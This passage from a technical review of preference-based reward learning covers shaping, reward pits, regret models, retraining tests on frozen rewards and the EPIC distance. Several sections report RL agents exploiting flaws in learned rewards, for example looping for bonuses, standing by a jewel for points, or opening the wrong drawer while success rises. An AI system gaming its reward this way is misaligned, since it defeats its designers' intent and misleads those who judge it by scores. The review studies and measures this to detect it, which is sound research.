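| Goal reward only | 0.56 | 76% | 23% |
| With straight-line potential | 0.45 | 61% | 53% |
| With shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 93% | 29% |

The shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line one in area, but its lead over the plain reward was only just statistically significant. The straight-line potential, which often directs the agent straight toward the lava, did no better than the plain reward, and the runs varied too much to show whether it did worse.

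It also had a less obvious fault, which comes from the rule that potentials must be 0 in states that end the episode. They are negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava, which ends the episode, raises the potential. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line version gives about +0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most about +0.12 for a step towards the goal. The bonuses add up to the same total over a whole episode either way, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that has only just started to learn responds to immediate rewards.

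Final success rates in this maze ranged from 61% to 93% for rewards with practically the same best policy. A gap in final return after a fixed amount of training is therefore weak evidence that one reward describes the task better than another. For this reason, some methods for directly comparing reward functions ignore potential shaping.

### Where learned rewards beat the engineered one

Christiano and colleagues offer shaping as the explanation for three of their results. In one, agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels slightly outperformed the baseline on the robotics tasks. They suggest that the learned reward was "slightly better shaped", because the fitting procedure gives positive rewards to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward.

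The corridor shows how this could work. A label applies to a whole clip and doesn't show which step earned the points. Suppose clips of three steps ending at the goal are labeled better than clips of three steps standing still. A network can fit these labels by giving each of the three steps to the goal a third of a point, and an agent trained on that network is rewarded from its first step forward.

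In the other two results, people would have supplied the shaping. On Ant, telling the judges to prioritize standing upright helped more than the engineered reward's bonus for staying upright. In Enduro, the game's score gives an untrained agent little to learn from, but the judges rewarded any progress towards passing a car.

The learned reward's advantage in Enduro also depended on the agent, since DQN trained on the game's own score does about as well as the agent trained on the learned reward. A shaped reward helps less when an agent can already learn to score points without it.

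Christiano and colleagues didn't run an experiment to test the shaping explanation, and other explanations are possible. On the robotics tasks, they gave agents with learned rewards a bonus for exploring, and they rescaled the learned rewards to a fixed spread. Either change could speed up learning regardless of what the labels contained. For Ant and Enduro, each result from human labels also comes from a single run.

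Some controls would help to separate these explanations:

- Train the baseline agent until its return stops rising. If it catches up, the learned reward had only made learning faster.
- Give the baseline agent the same exploration bonus and the same reward scale. If it then matches the other agent, those settings account for the win.
- Estimate the value of each state under the engineered reward, and add these values to the baseline's reward as a potential. If the baseline then learns as fast as the other agent, shaping is at least a sufficient explanation.
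- For Ant, have a program answer the comparisons by the contractors' rule, with uprightness first and speed as the tie-breaker, and repeat the run with several seeds. If these agents do as well as the one trained on human labels, the instruction explains the result.

The value estimates for the potential have to come from an agent that has already learned the task, so this control can test the explanation but can't reduce training time.

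### Reward pits

Ibarz and colleagues expected people to be most useful in games that are hard to explore, where they could reward promising steps long before any points appeared, but found the opposite. Their annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, but the resulting rewards contained what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. The researchers cite MacGlashan and colleagues, who had also argued that people are bad at shaping rewards. Beamrider, the one game where human labels did better, may be an exception, since the researchers think the annotator's shaping probably helped there.

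They don't explain how the pits form, but the bicycle example suggests one way. If a person prefers clips of the agent approaching a door, but the labels don't also teach the network that walking away is bad, the agent can go back and forth to collect the reward for approaching again and again. In the corridor, if each step forwards earns a third of a point and a step back earns nothing, walking to the goal gives a return of 0.90, while pacing between the first two cells forever gives 1.75. If each step back subtracted a third of a point, pacing would give 0.18.

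The instructions may have made this harder for annotators to notice. In the 2017 Atari experiments, contractors were told to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Ibarz and colleagues gave their annotators the same instruction. An annotator who follows it will approve of the agent walking towards the same door as readily the hundredth time as the first.

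A one-sided bonus can prevent learning altogether. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried rewarding every move that reduced the agent's straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 agents they trained on this reward learned to reach the goal. Almost all of their episodes contained loops, and an agent that looped until time ran out collected more than 11 points in bonuses, while reaching the goal was worth at most 1. Most agents trained with the straight-line potential, which used the same distances, did learn to reach the goal.

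### When people judge decisions

The usual formula for fitting rewards assumes that people compare total rewards, but they may instead judge the agent's decisions, as in the earlier example of a car speeding towards a cliff. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a formula for this second possibility in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose between them at random, but most people would surely prefer the clip where the agent heads for the goal.

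To put a number on the quality of a decision, let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected return available from state $s$, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ there and acting as well as possible afterwards. The optimal advantage is the difference:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The regret of a clip is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed, so a clip of faultless play has a regret of 0. Each step away from the goal wastes one step and needs another to undo it, so the clip with two such steps has a regret of 4. The regret model puts the sums of optimal advantages into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the sums of rewards:

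$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum A^*(\sigma^1)}{\exp \sum A^*(\sigma^1) + \exp \sum A^*(\sigma^2)}$$

For the two clips, this gives a probability of $1 / (1 + e^{-4})$, or 98%, that a person prefers the steps towards the goal. Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a grid-world game and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) ask what happens if people judge by regret but researchers fit the usual formula. The two formulas have the same form, so a network that fits the answers will approximate the optimal advantage, and the researchers will mistake it for a reward. This mistake does little harm. In the corridor, the optimal advantage is 0 for each correct step and −0.081 for standing still in the first cell. These are the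 totals in the corridor table, which used the cells' values as potentials. The match holds in general, so an agent trained on the exact optimal advantage has the same best policies as one trained on the engineered reward, and can find them by looking one step ahead.

The researchers trained agents with Q-learning in 100 random grid worlds. The agents learned fastest from the exact optimal advantage, more slowly from an approximation fitted to 100,000 comparisons, and slowest from the true reward. These results reflect ideal conditions for regret-based labels, because a program that knew the best policy produced the labels without errors. The researchers also tuned the Q-learning settings on ten of the fitted functions, which may have favoured the fitted functions over the true reward.

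The agent learns faster because the labels already contain knowledge about the task. A judge who can tell good decisions from bad ones has, in effect, solved the task, and each answer conveys part of the solution. An agent with the exact optimal advantage function needs no further training, since it can take the action with the highest advantage in each state. The researchers recommend using the fitted function this way if people do judge by regret.

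Regret could help explain the results for Ant and Enduro, where people supplied the labels, but not the success with 1,400 synthetic labels, because the program that produced those compared total rewards. The explanation also assumes that annotators can recognise good play, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely when annotators know little about the task. An annotator who judges by regret will still give misleading answers if they wrongly believe that a corridor in Montezuma's Revenge leads somewhere useful.

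### Loops that pay

Treating the fitted function as a reward can keep an agent from reaching its goal. Because the comparisons don't fix the function's zero point, the best action in a state may have a value above or below 0. Suppose the network in the corridor adds 0.2 to every step. Walking to the goal now gives a return of 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162, or about 0.54, while standing still in the first cell earns 0.119 per step, which adds up to 1.19 if the agent never leaves, so the agent will stay in the corridor.

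Knox and colleagues tested this with 1,080 fitted functions across 90 small grid worlds. For each function, they compared an agent that treated it as a reward with an agent that took the action with the highest value. The two agents performed differently in only 75 cases. In 73 of them, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the most rewarding loop in the grid had a positive or negative total and whether the agent should finish the task. The other two were near-ties.

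A partial remedy is to let some clips run past the end of the episode, with a reward of 0 for every step after the end. In the corridor, three correct steps and three idle steps after reaching the goal both have a regret of 0, so people who judge by regret should have no preference between them. A network that adds 0.2 to each step before the end wrongly predicts totals of 0.6 and 0, so training on this comparison pushes the constant toward 0. In the experiments, such clips brought the highest value in each state closer to 0, but did not eliminate the gap. Without them, agents that used the learned function as a reward performed poorly. Knox and colleagues suspect this is partly why so many researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, give every episode the same length.

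## Training a new agent on the frozen reward

Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. trained their agents on rewards that kept changing as new labels arrived, so the agents' scores are weak evidence about the quality of the final reward. Suppose a reward network gives a running robot too many points for lying on its back and kicking. The agent starts kicking, judges who see clips of this prefer almost anything else, and the next update lowers the reward for kicking. The agent then stops, and its final score doesn't reflect the mistake.

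This process only corrects mistakes about behaviour that the agent tries. Suppose the final network gives 1 point per step for running, as the engineered reward does, but 3 points per step for sliding along upside down, which the co-trained agent never tried. Over 1,000 steps of running, the co-trained agent earns 1,000 points under either reward. A new agent begins with random movements, so it may well end up on its back and discover sliding. Over 1,000 steps of sliding, it would then earn 3,000 points under the learned reward and almost nothing under the engineered one.

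### The retraining test

The way to find such mistakes is to train a new agent on the finished reward:

1. Learn a reward in the usual way, with a co-trained agent supplying the clips.
2. Freeze the reward network, so that it gets no more labels or updates.
3. Create a new agent with random initial weights and none of the first agent's experience.
4. Train it on the frozen reward alone, with the same algorithm, settings and budget as a baseline agent trained on the engineered reward.
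5. Record its return under both the learned and the engineered reward throughout training.
6. Repeat with several learned rewards, and with several new agents for each.

A low score for the retrained agent doesn't by itself prove that the reward is wrong, since the agent may have failed to learn. To tell which is the case, researchers can also score the co-trained agent under the frozen reward and compare it with the retrained agent.

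| Retrained agent's learned return | Retrained agent's engineered return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| At least as high as the co-trained agent's | At least as high | The reward can train a new agent |
| Higher | Lower | The reward ranks the worse behaviour first |
| Lower | Lower | The new agent didn't find the behaviour that the reward ranks first |

In the last case, more training or better exploration might help. When the learned return is higher and the engineered return lower, more training will probably make things worse.

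### Labels from the start of training only

In a related 2017 experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the synthetic labels at the beginning, from an agent that had barely learned anything, and trained on the resulting reward without collecting more. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

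Christiano and colleagues think this happens because an agent visits different situations as it improves, so early clips teach the network only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses points constantly and hardly ever wins one, so its clips can teach the network that missing the ball is bad but contain little about scoring. An agent can then maximize that partial reward by keeping a rally going forever. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

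### Frozen rewards in Atari games

If early labels miss skilled play, a reward learned from labels collected throughout training might do better. Ibarz and colleagues tested this in their nine Atari games. For each game, they took the reward from the most successful run with all 6,800 labels, froze it and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps.

The frozen reward did not do significantly better than the original training with fresh labels in any game, although a fixed reward should be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The researchers plotted one run for each of these three games, and the return predicted by the reward network rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, so the agents were learning well but optimizing the wrong objective.

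The same researchers had also compared learned and true rewards on the behaviour of successful co-trained agents. With synthetic labels, the two generally agreed well, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. Evidently, this didn't guarantee that they would also agree on the behaviour another agent would find.

Part of the problem was that the learned rewards matched the true ones less closely over 25 steps, the length of a labelled clip. Ibarz and colleagues think this made the learned reward exploitable in some games. For example, a network might give points for standing next to a jewel as well as for picking it up. This error hardly matters for an agent that takes the jewel and leaves, but another agent could stand there and collect points indefinitely. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, rewards are also rare, which makes them harder to learn because many pairs of clips contain no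 points and give the network little information.

When annotators keep labeling new clips during training, they can mark a trick that exploits the learned reward as bad once it appears often. Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose during ordinary training, especially when labels were noisy, but the exploitation persisted only when the reward was frozen. This result is encouraging for training with a person in the loop, but it counts against reusing the finished reward elsewhere.

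### More practice for one agent, worse results for the next

The Atari test took up only half a page of a longer study, but *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about retraining. It uses Half-Cheetah, whose engineered reward is little more than forward speed minus a penalty for large actions, so a complicated goal can't explain the retraining failures the paper reports.

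The researchers learned each reward from 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. They varied the co-trained agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, giving 50 retrained agents per setting.

Longer practice raised the returns of co-trained agents but lowered those of retrained agents. A researcher who looked only at co-trained agents would therefore choose 8 million steps, the setting whose rewards were worst for training new agents. The 50 retrained agents per setting share only ten rewards, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent runs would, but still far more than earlier retraining tests did.

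McKinney and colleagues attribute the result to the range of behaviour in the labelled clips. In an example from the 8-million-step setting, nearly all the clips showed high-reward behaviour, while in one from the 1-million-step setting they were spread much more evenly from bad to good.

The schedule shows how this can happen. With equal rounds, each round has 40 comparisons, and the agent trains for 20,000 steps between rounds in the short setting and 160,000 in the long one. Suppose the robot needs 400,000 steps to get from flailing to running, and each round uses fresh clips. In the short setting, the transition takes 20 rounds and produces 800 comparisons. In the long setting, it takes two and a half rounds and produces about 100, while the other 1,900 compare good running with slightly better running. A new agent starts out flailing, so it begins with the behaviour on which the network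 has had the least feedback.

This account is plausible but is still a hypothesis, because the experiment changed the clips only indirectly. A more direct test would be to add clips of clumsy movement to the labels from the long setting, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the retrained agents recover.

The effect also didn't appear in a ten-by-ten grid world with a single goal, where McKinney and colleagues found that retrained agents did slightly better than co-trained ones and longer practice didn't hurt them. They suggest that an agent in such a small world either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails, which makes a gradual decline unlikely. Even there, the learned rewards moved further from the engineered one after 400,000 steps of practice, according to a measure that compares reward functions directly.

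### Averaging five networks

A second grid world shows what can go wrong in places the clips don't cover. It has 20 by 20 cells, and a wall with a narrow gap divides it into an inside and an outside half. The agent earns reward for staying inside. Co-trained agents soon stay there, and few labelled clips show the outside.

McKinney and colleagues retrained by directly calculating a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward, so poor learning can't explain a new agent's low returns. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the co-trained agent and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When they averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its co-trained counterpart. Averaging hardly changed the co-trained agents' scores, so the usual test, which measures only those scores, would have missed the improvement.

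Without data about the outside, the network's output there is mostly accidental, and some cells get very high rewards, which the researchers call "reward delusions". Averaging makes such extremes rarer. If the errors of five networks are independent and each has standard deviation $s$, their average has standard deviation

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.45\,s.$$

Suppose the best inside cell is worth 10 points, and a network's outputs for 200 outside cells have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. A single network gives more than 10 points to about 2.3% of those cells, or four or five of them. One such cell is enough to attract the new agent. Averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation to about 2.2, and the chance that any of the 200 cells exceeds 10 points falls below one in a thousand.

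Networks trained on the same clips often share errors, which averaging doesn't remove. Ibarz and colleagues used a single network, so averaging might have helped in their three worst games, but the grid-world results don't show whether it would have. McKinney and colleagues themselves warn that remedies that work in small experiments may not address the problem in larger ones.

### Is a good policy enough?

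An obvious objection to all this is that people who train a robot to run want a running robot, and once they have one, they can delete the reward network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that a good policy is the actual goal and often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward.

McKinney and colleagues accept this for anyone who needs only a policy that works passably in the exact environment where it trained. But they argue that such a person has a method for learning policies from preferences, with the reward network as a training aid, and shouldn't claim to have learned a reward function. They would expect a real reward function to work with a better algorithm or a different kind of agent. *DrS* (2024), which presents a method for learning reusable rewards, also addresses why anyone needs the reward once they have the policy. It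 argues that when the environment's dynamics change, training a new policy on the old reward can work better than transferring the old policy.

Both sides are right, one about the trained agent and the other about the learned reward. A co-trained agent's high score supports the claim that labels and training together produce a good agent, and a failed retraining test doesn't refute that claim. But if the claim goes no further, each new agent needs its own labels, which can take a person about nine hours for one Atari game. Someone who hopes to avoid that work by reusing the reward needs evidence from agents that didn't help create it.

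### Rewards made for reuse

Collecting new labels for every task is still common. Wang and colleagues describe it as typical in robotics, and propose transferring preferences from earlier tasks to unseen ones. Their method uses a frozen network, which represents the preferences learned earlier, to generate artificial labels on the new task, where the agent learns online. This differs from simply reusing a frozen reward.

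Other researchers train one large reward model for many tasks and robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models, which process both images and text, to grade a robot's progress on a written instruction from 1 to 5, based on a video. Most available recordings show successes, so the researchers added failures by pairing successful videos with instructions the robot hadn't followed and by cutting other videos off before the task was finished.

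In preliminary experiments on three simulated tasks, agents trained on learned progress grades succeeded nearly as often as agents trained on the true reward. A learned yes-or-no judgment of success worked much less well. Rewards that graded unseen episodes more accurately also trained better agents, with a correlation of 0.83. However, the comparison included an untuned model and unfinished versions of the reward, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between bad rewards and good ones. On real robots, the finished 8-billion-parameter model narrowed but didn't close the gap with rewards supplied by people.

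Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. They also played parts of successful videos backwards to teach the model that progress can be undone. They report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best competing method across several ways of using the model to train policies. These figures show that the model is useful, but they do not measure how close it comes to an engineered reward.

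The simulated RoboReward agents had already learned from demonstrations before they trained on the reward. This is an easier test than starting from random movements, because an agent that starts near sensible behaviour is less likely to encounter the reward's mistakes.

### When success and exploitation rise together

Even with such a head start, agents can exploit a frozen reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with a simulated robot arm whose task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It already succeeded on 17% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead on another 14%. They trained it further on different frozen rewards and, as a control, on the simulator's signal for task completion. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

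| Reward used for training | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8-billion-parameter model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

In the Atari games, the falling score revealed the exploitation. Here the success rate rose, so a researcher who tracked only success would have concluded that both learned rewards worked. The problem also carried over to a real robot arm. After training on Robometer in simulation, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% before this training and 10% when trained on the completion signal instead.

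A standard accuracy check would have missed this too. Given a random success and a random failure by the initial agent, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. When the agent failed by opening the wrong drawer, that falls to 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure is higher because most failures are attempts that get nowhere, which are easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises the agent for moving away from its initial policy $\pi_0$. If $r(\tau)$ is the reward for an attempt $\tau$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy makes each attempt as likely as

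$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave the initial agent's successes an average reward of 0.64 and its wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average for all attempts was 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18.

If every attempt earned the average reward for its outcome and $\beta$ were 0.5, the formula would multiply the share of successes by $e^{1.28}$, or 3.6, the share of wrong drawers by 3.4 and the share of other failures by 1.4. After rescaling to 100%, successes rise from 17% to 30%, wrong drawers rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong drawers become more common even though the reward ranks them slightly below successes.

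Researchers can therefore check the reward before any training by recording the initial agent's attempts, sorting them by outcome and seeing whether a bad outcome scores above the attempts it would replace. The check was correct in all nine of the researchers' main studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But it requires researchers to know which bad outcomes to look for, and the initial agent must already produce them. A full training run can uncover tricks that nobody thought of.

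The researchers also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, they moved every object that the instruction didn't mention back to its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then received almost no reward. Successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9, similar to the results with the completion signal.

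### Has retraining become standard?

Testing practice depends on the kind of reward. A general-purpose robot reward exists before the agents that use it, so it is natural to test it on new agents. But in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent's success depends not only on the reward but also on its starting policy, exploration and learning algorithm. They recommend testing a reward first on easier tasks, such as choosing between finished attempts, and leaving full training until last, because training drives an agent toward the reward's errors.

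Researchers who learn a reward for a single task still commonly train the agent alongside it. *CoRe* (2026), for example, gets its preferences from a vision-language model and updates the agent and the reward together. Some papers do train a new agent on the frozen reward, but they often report this outside their main results. In a supplementary experiment, *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023) trained new agents in a maze on a reward derived from two existing models of behaviour. These agents earned about 74% as much as agents trained on the true reward.

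*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses preferences to correct a flawed hand-written reward. The researchers describe their retraining test in an appendix and cite McKinney and colleagues as the reason for running it. New agents trained on the corrected rewards came close to the best achievable return in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar management. When the researchers kept training for longer than they had while learning the corrections, the pandemic agents improved but the blood-sugar agents got worse.

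They advise training new agents for the same number of steps as were used during the repair. This is sensible when repeating the original set-up with a new seed, but less helpful when using a stronger algorithm, because an agent that learns faster may reach the reward's weak spots within the same number of steps.

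## Comparing reward functions without training an agent

When researchers freeze a reward and train a new agent on it, they are still judging the reward by what one kind of agent learns in one environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that such a test can reject a good reward because the training algorithm can't learn from it, or accept a bad one because the agent never reaches the situations where the reward is wrong.

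Their example of a bad reward that passes uses three states, A, B and C. A person likes A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, as it should. If something later blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, which the person likes least.

Researchers know a benchmark's engineered reward, so they can compare the learned reward with it directly. Suppose the person's rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, and the learned rewards are 3, 1 and 2. The correlation between the two lists is only 0.5, so researchers can detect the error before anything blocks the way to A.

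Comparing raw reward values can be misleading. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does potential shaping, which can change the values even more. Conversely, rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for reaching a goal are almost equal, but the first draws the agent to the goal and the second keeps it away. A useful measure must respond only to differences that affect the best policy.

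### How EPIC works

Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) measures the distance between any two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale factor.

The calculation starts by putting each reward into a standard form, which the researchers call canonical. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for leaving state $s$, taken over random actions and random next states, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m(s)$ over all states. The canonical form of a reward $R$ is

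$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m.$$

Apart from a constant, the added terms are potential shaping with $m$ as the potential, and they cancel any shaping already in the reward. Roughly, if a designer raises a state's potential by 1, every reward for leaving that state falls by 1. The state's average reward falls too, and because the formula subtracts it, the two changes cancel.

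The next step is to calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical forms and convert it into a distance, called the Pearson distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The Pearson distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance.

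To calculate a correlation, researchers need a list of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that follows. The coverage distribution determines which transitions go on the list and how much weight each gets. Researchers might weight all transitions equally or record the ones an agent makes while acting at random. If they leave out a state altogether, the rewards there have no effect on the distance.

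### An example with two states

Suppose a world has two states, x and y, and the agent chooses the next state with each action. It earns 1 point for arriving in y and nothing for arriving in x, and the discount factor is 0.5. A designer shapes this reward with a potential of 0 at x and 2 at y. Moving from x to y, for example, now earns an extra 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 point.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of either reward |
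|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x to y | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| y to x | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| y to y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With equal weight on the four moves, the correlation between the original and shaped rewards is about 0.71. Their Pearson distance is √((1 − 0.71) / 2), or about 0.38, even though both rewards have the same best policy.

Under the shaped reward, moves from x earn 1 point on average, moves from y earn −1, and the overall average is 0. The canonical value of moving from x to y is 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5. Under the original reward, all three averages are 0.5, and the same move has a canonical value of 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5. The canonical values of the other three moves also match, so the EPIC distance is 0.

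### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Regret here means the return, under the engineered reward $R$, that an agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward $\hat R$ instead of the best policy for $R$:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

The term $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the rewards, and $K$ depends on the coverage distribution. $K$ must be large enough that $K$ times each transition's weight is at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time step. If either policy makes a transition with zero weight, no such $K$ exists and the guarantee doesn't hold. Otherwise, the guarantee also applies in new environments with the same states, actions and discount factor, unlike the result of a test with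 one trained agent.

The two-state example shows how weak the guarantee can be. Each move has a weight of a quarter, and the best policy eventually stays in y on every step, so $K$ is 4. If $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the root mean square of the four original rewards, it is 0.71, and the regret is at most about 90 times the EPIC distance. But the best policy earns 2 points and the worst earns 0, so the regret can't exceed 2 at any distance. The bound therefore adds information only when the distance is below about 0.022, which requires a correlation above 0.999. The theorem proves that regret vanishes as the distance goes to 0, but we need experiments to learn what a distance of 0.1 means in practice.

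A large distance between two reward functions doesn't guarantee any regret. If the next state is random regardless of the agent's actions, every policy earns the same return, so even a very inaccurate reward causes no regret.

The EPIC distance between two rewards can still be a useful warning that they could lead to different behavior if the environment changes. In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that have the same best route when every move succeeds, so agents trained there could behave identically. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under one of the rewards takes a route with a 1-point penalty to stay away from a cliff with a 4-point penalty. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.27, even though the coverage distribution included only moves that succeed.

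### A maze with a movable wall

The main experiment with learned rewards used PointMaze, a task where the agent moves a point around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned rewards by regression onto the engineered reward, from synthetic preference comparisons, and from expert demonstrations using two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). AIRL trains a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, trains the agent to fool that network, and takes the reward from the network. The reward depends only on the state in one version and on both the state and the action in the other.

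Gleave and colleagues then trained nine new agents on each finished reward in the original maze, and nine more in a maze where the wall had moved to block the old route. The table gives the agents' average returns under the engineered reward, where closer to 0 is better, and each reward's EPIC distance from the engineered one. The distances were computed using three coverage distributions, recorded from random actions, from an expert, and from an agent that switched between the two.

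| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
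| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, the learned rewards with a small EPIC distance, among the four tested, produced good agents, and those with a large distance produced bad ones. The AIRL results also show that a co-trained agent's score can be misleading. The agents trained alongside the two AIRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as agents trained on the engineered reward, but new agents performed very badly. Calculating the EPIC distance would have revealed a problem without training a new agent.

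With the wall moved, agents trained on the preference reward did better than agents trained on the engineered reward, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two averages don't overlap. No distance from the engineered reward could have predicted this, because the engineered reward's distance from itself is 0, the lowest possible. The preference reward may have been easier to learn from.

Moving the wall also exposed less than the example with A, B and C might suggest, because every reward that trained bad agents in the second maze had already done so in the first. Only the co-trained agents did well with a bad reward, and ordinary retraining was enough to show that the reward was bad.

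The preference reward learned from clips covering five million time steps, with a program answering every comparison, so its small distance from the engineered reward doesn't show how close a reward learned from a few hundred human answers would be.

### Mirages and narrow coverage

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make their own method fail. It matches the engineered reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Random movement seldom reaches that spot and the expert's route doesn't lead there, so Mirage looks almost identical to the engineered reward under either coverage distribution. In a mixture of the two, the expert actions lead around the wall and the random actions then lead off the expert's route, often enough reaching the spot to raise the distance to 0.397.

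The researchers knew where they had put the mirage, but nobody knows where the errors are in a real learned reward, and a mixture of two policies could miss them as easily as a single policy could. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that any such test, including training an agent, only provides evidence about the transitions it visits.

Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined a random agent to a tiny square away from the goal, the regression reward's distance rose to 0.705. That is worse than the 0.558 for the AIRL reward based on states and actions, although agents trained on the regression reward did far better. They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. Including impossible ones, such as jumps across the maze, puts weight on transitions that can't happen and weakens the guarantee.

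EPIC's advantage is speed. On a simpler task, where the agent moves along a line, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds. The researchers estimate that training three agents for each reward would have taken about four hours.

### Comparing returns over whole episodes

A simpler method is to record some episodes, compute each one's return under both reward functions, and measure how well the returns correlate. Ibarz and colleagues made scatter plots of these returns for their Atari agents. Gleave and colleagues converted the correlation into a Pearson distance, called episode return correlation, and used it as a baseline for EPIC.

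Correlating episode returns works well if all the episodes start in the same state, because shaping then adds the same amount to every return. If the starting states vary, shaping can distort the result badly. Suppose two episodes from one starting point have returns of 1 and 2, and so do two episodes from another. If a designer adds a potential of 10 at the first starting point and 0 everywhere else, the returns become −9 and −8 from the first and stay at 1 and 2 from the second. The correlation with the original returns is only 0.10, which gives a distance of 0.67 between two equivalent rewards. On the task with a line, where starting positions vary, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

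Episode return correlation can still detect similarities between rewards that EPIC misses. On Hopper, EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between any reward for running and any reward for doing backflips. Episode return correlation gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction of travel. The researchers advise against relying on episode return correlation alone, because reward shaping is so common.

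### Impossible transitions

EPIC's canonical form averages rewards over random next states, including ones the agent could never reach in a single step. For a home robot, this would include the reward for teleporting across a room. A hand-engineered reward function specifies a value for such a transition, but a learned one was never trained on anything similar, so its output could be almost anything.

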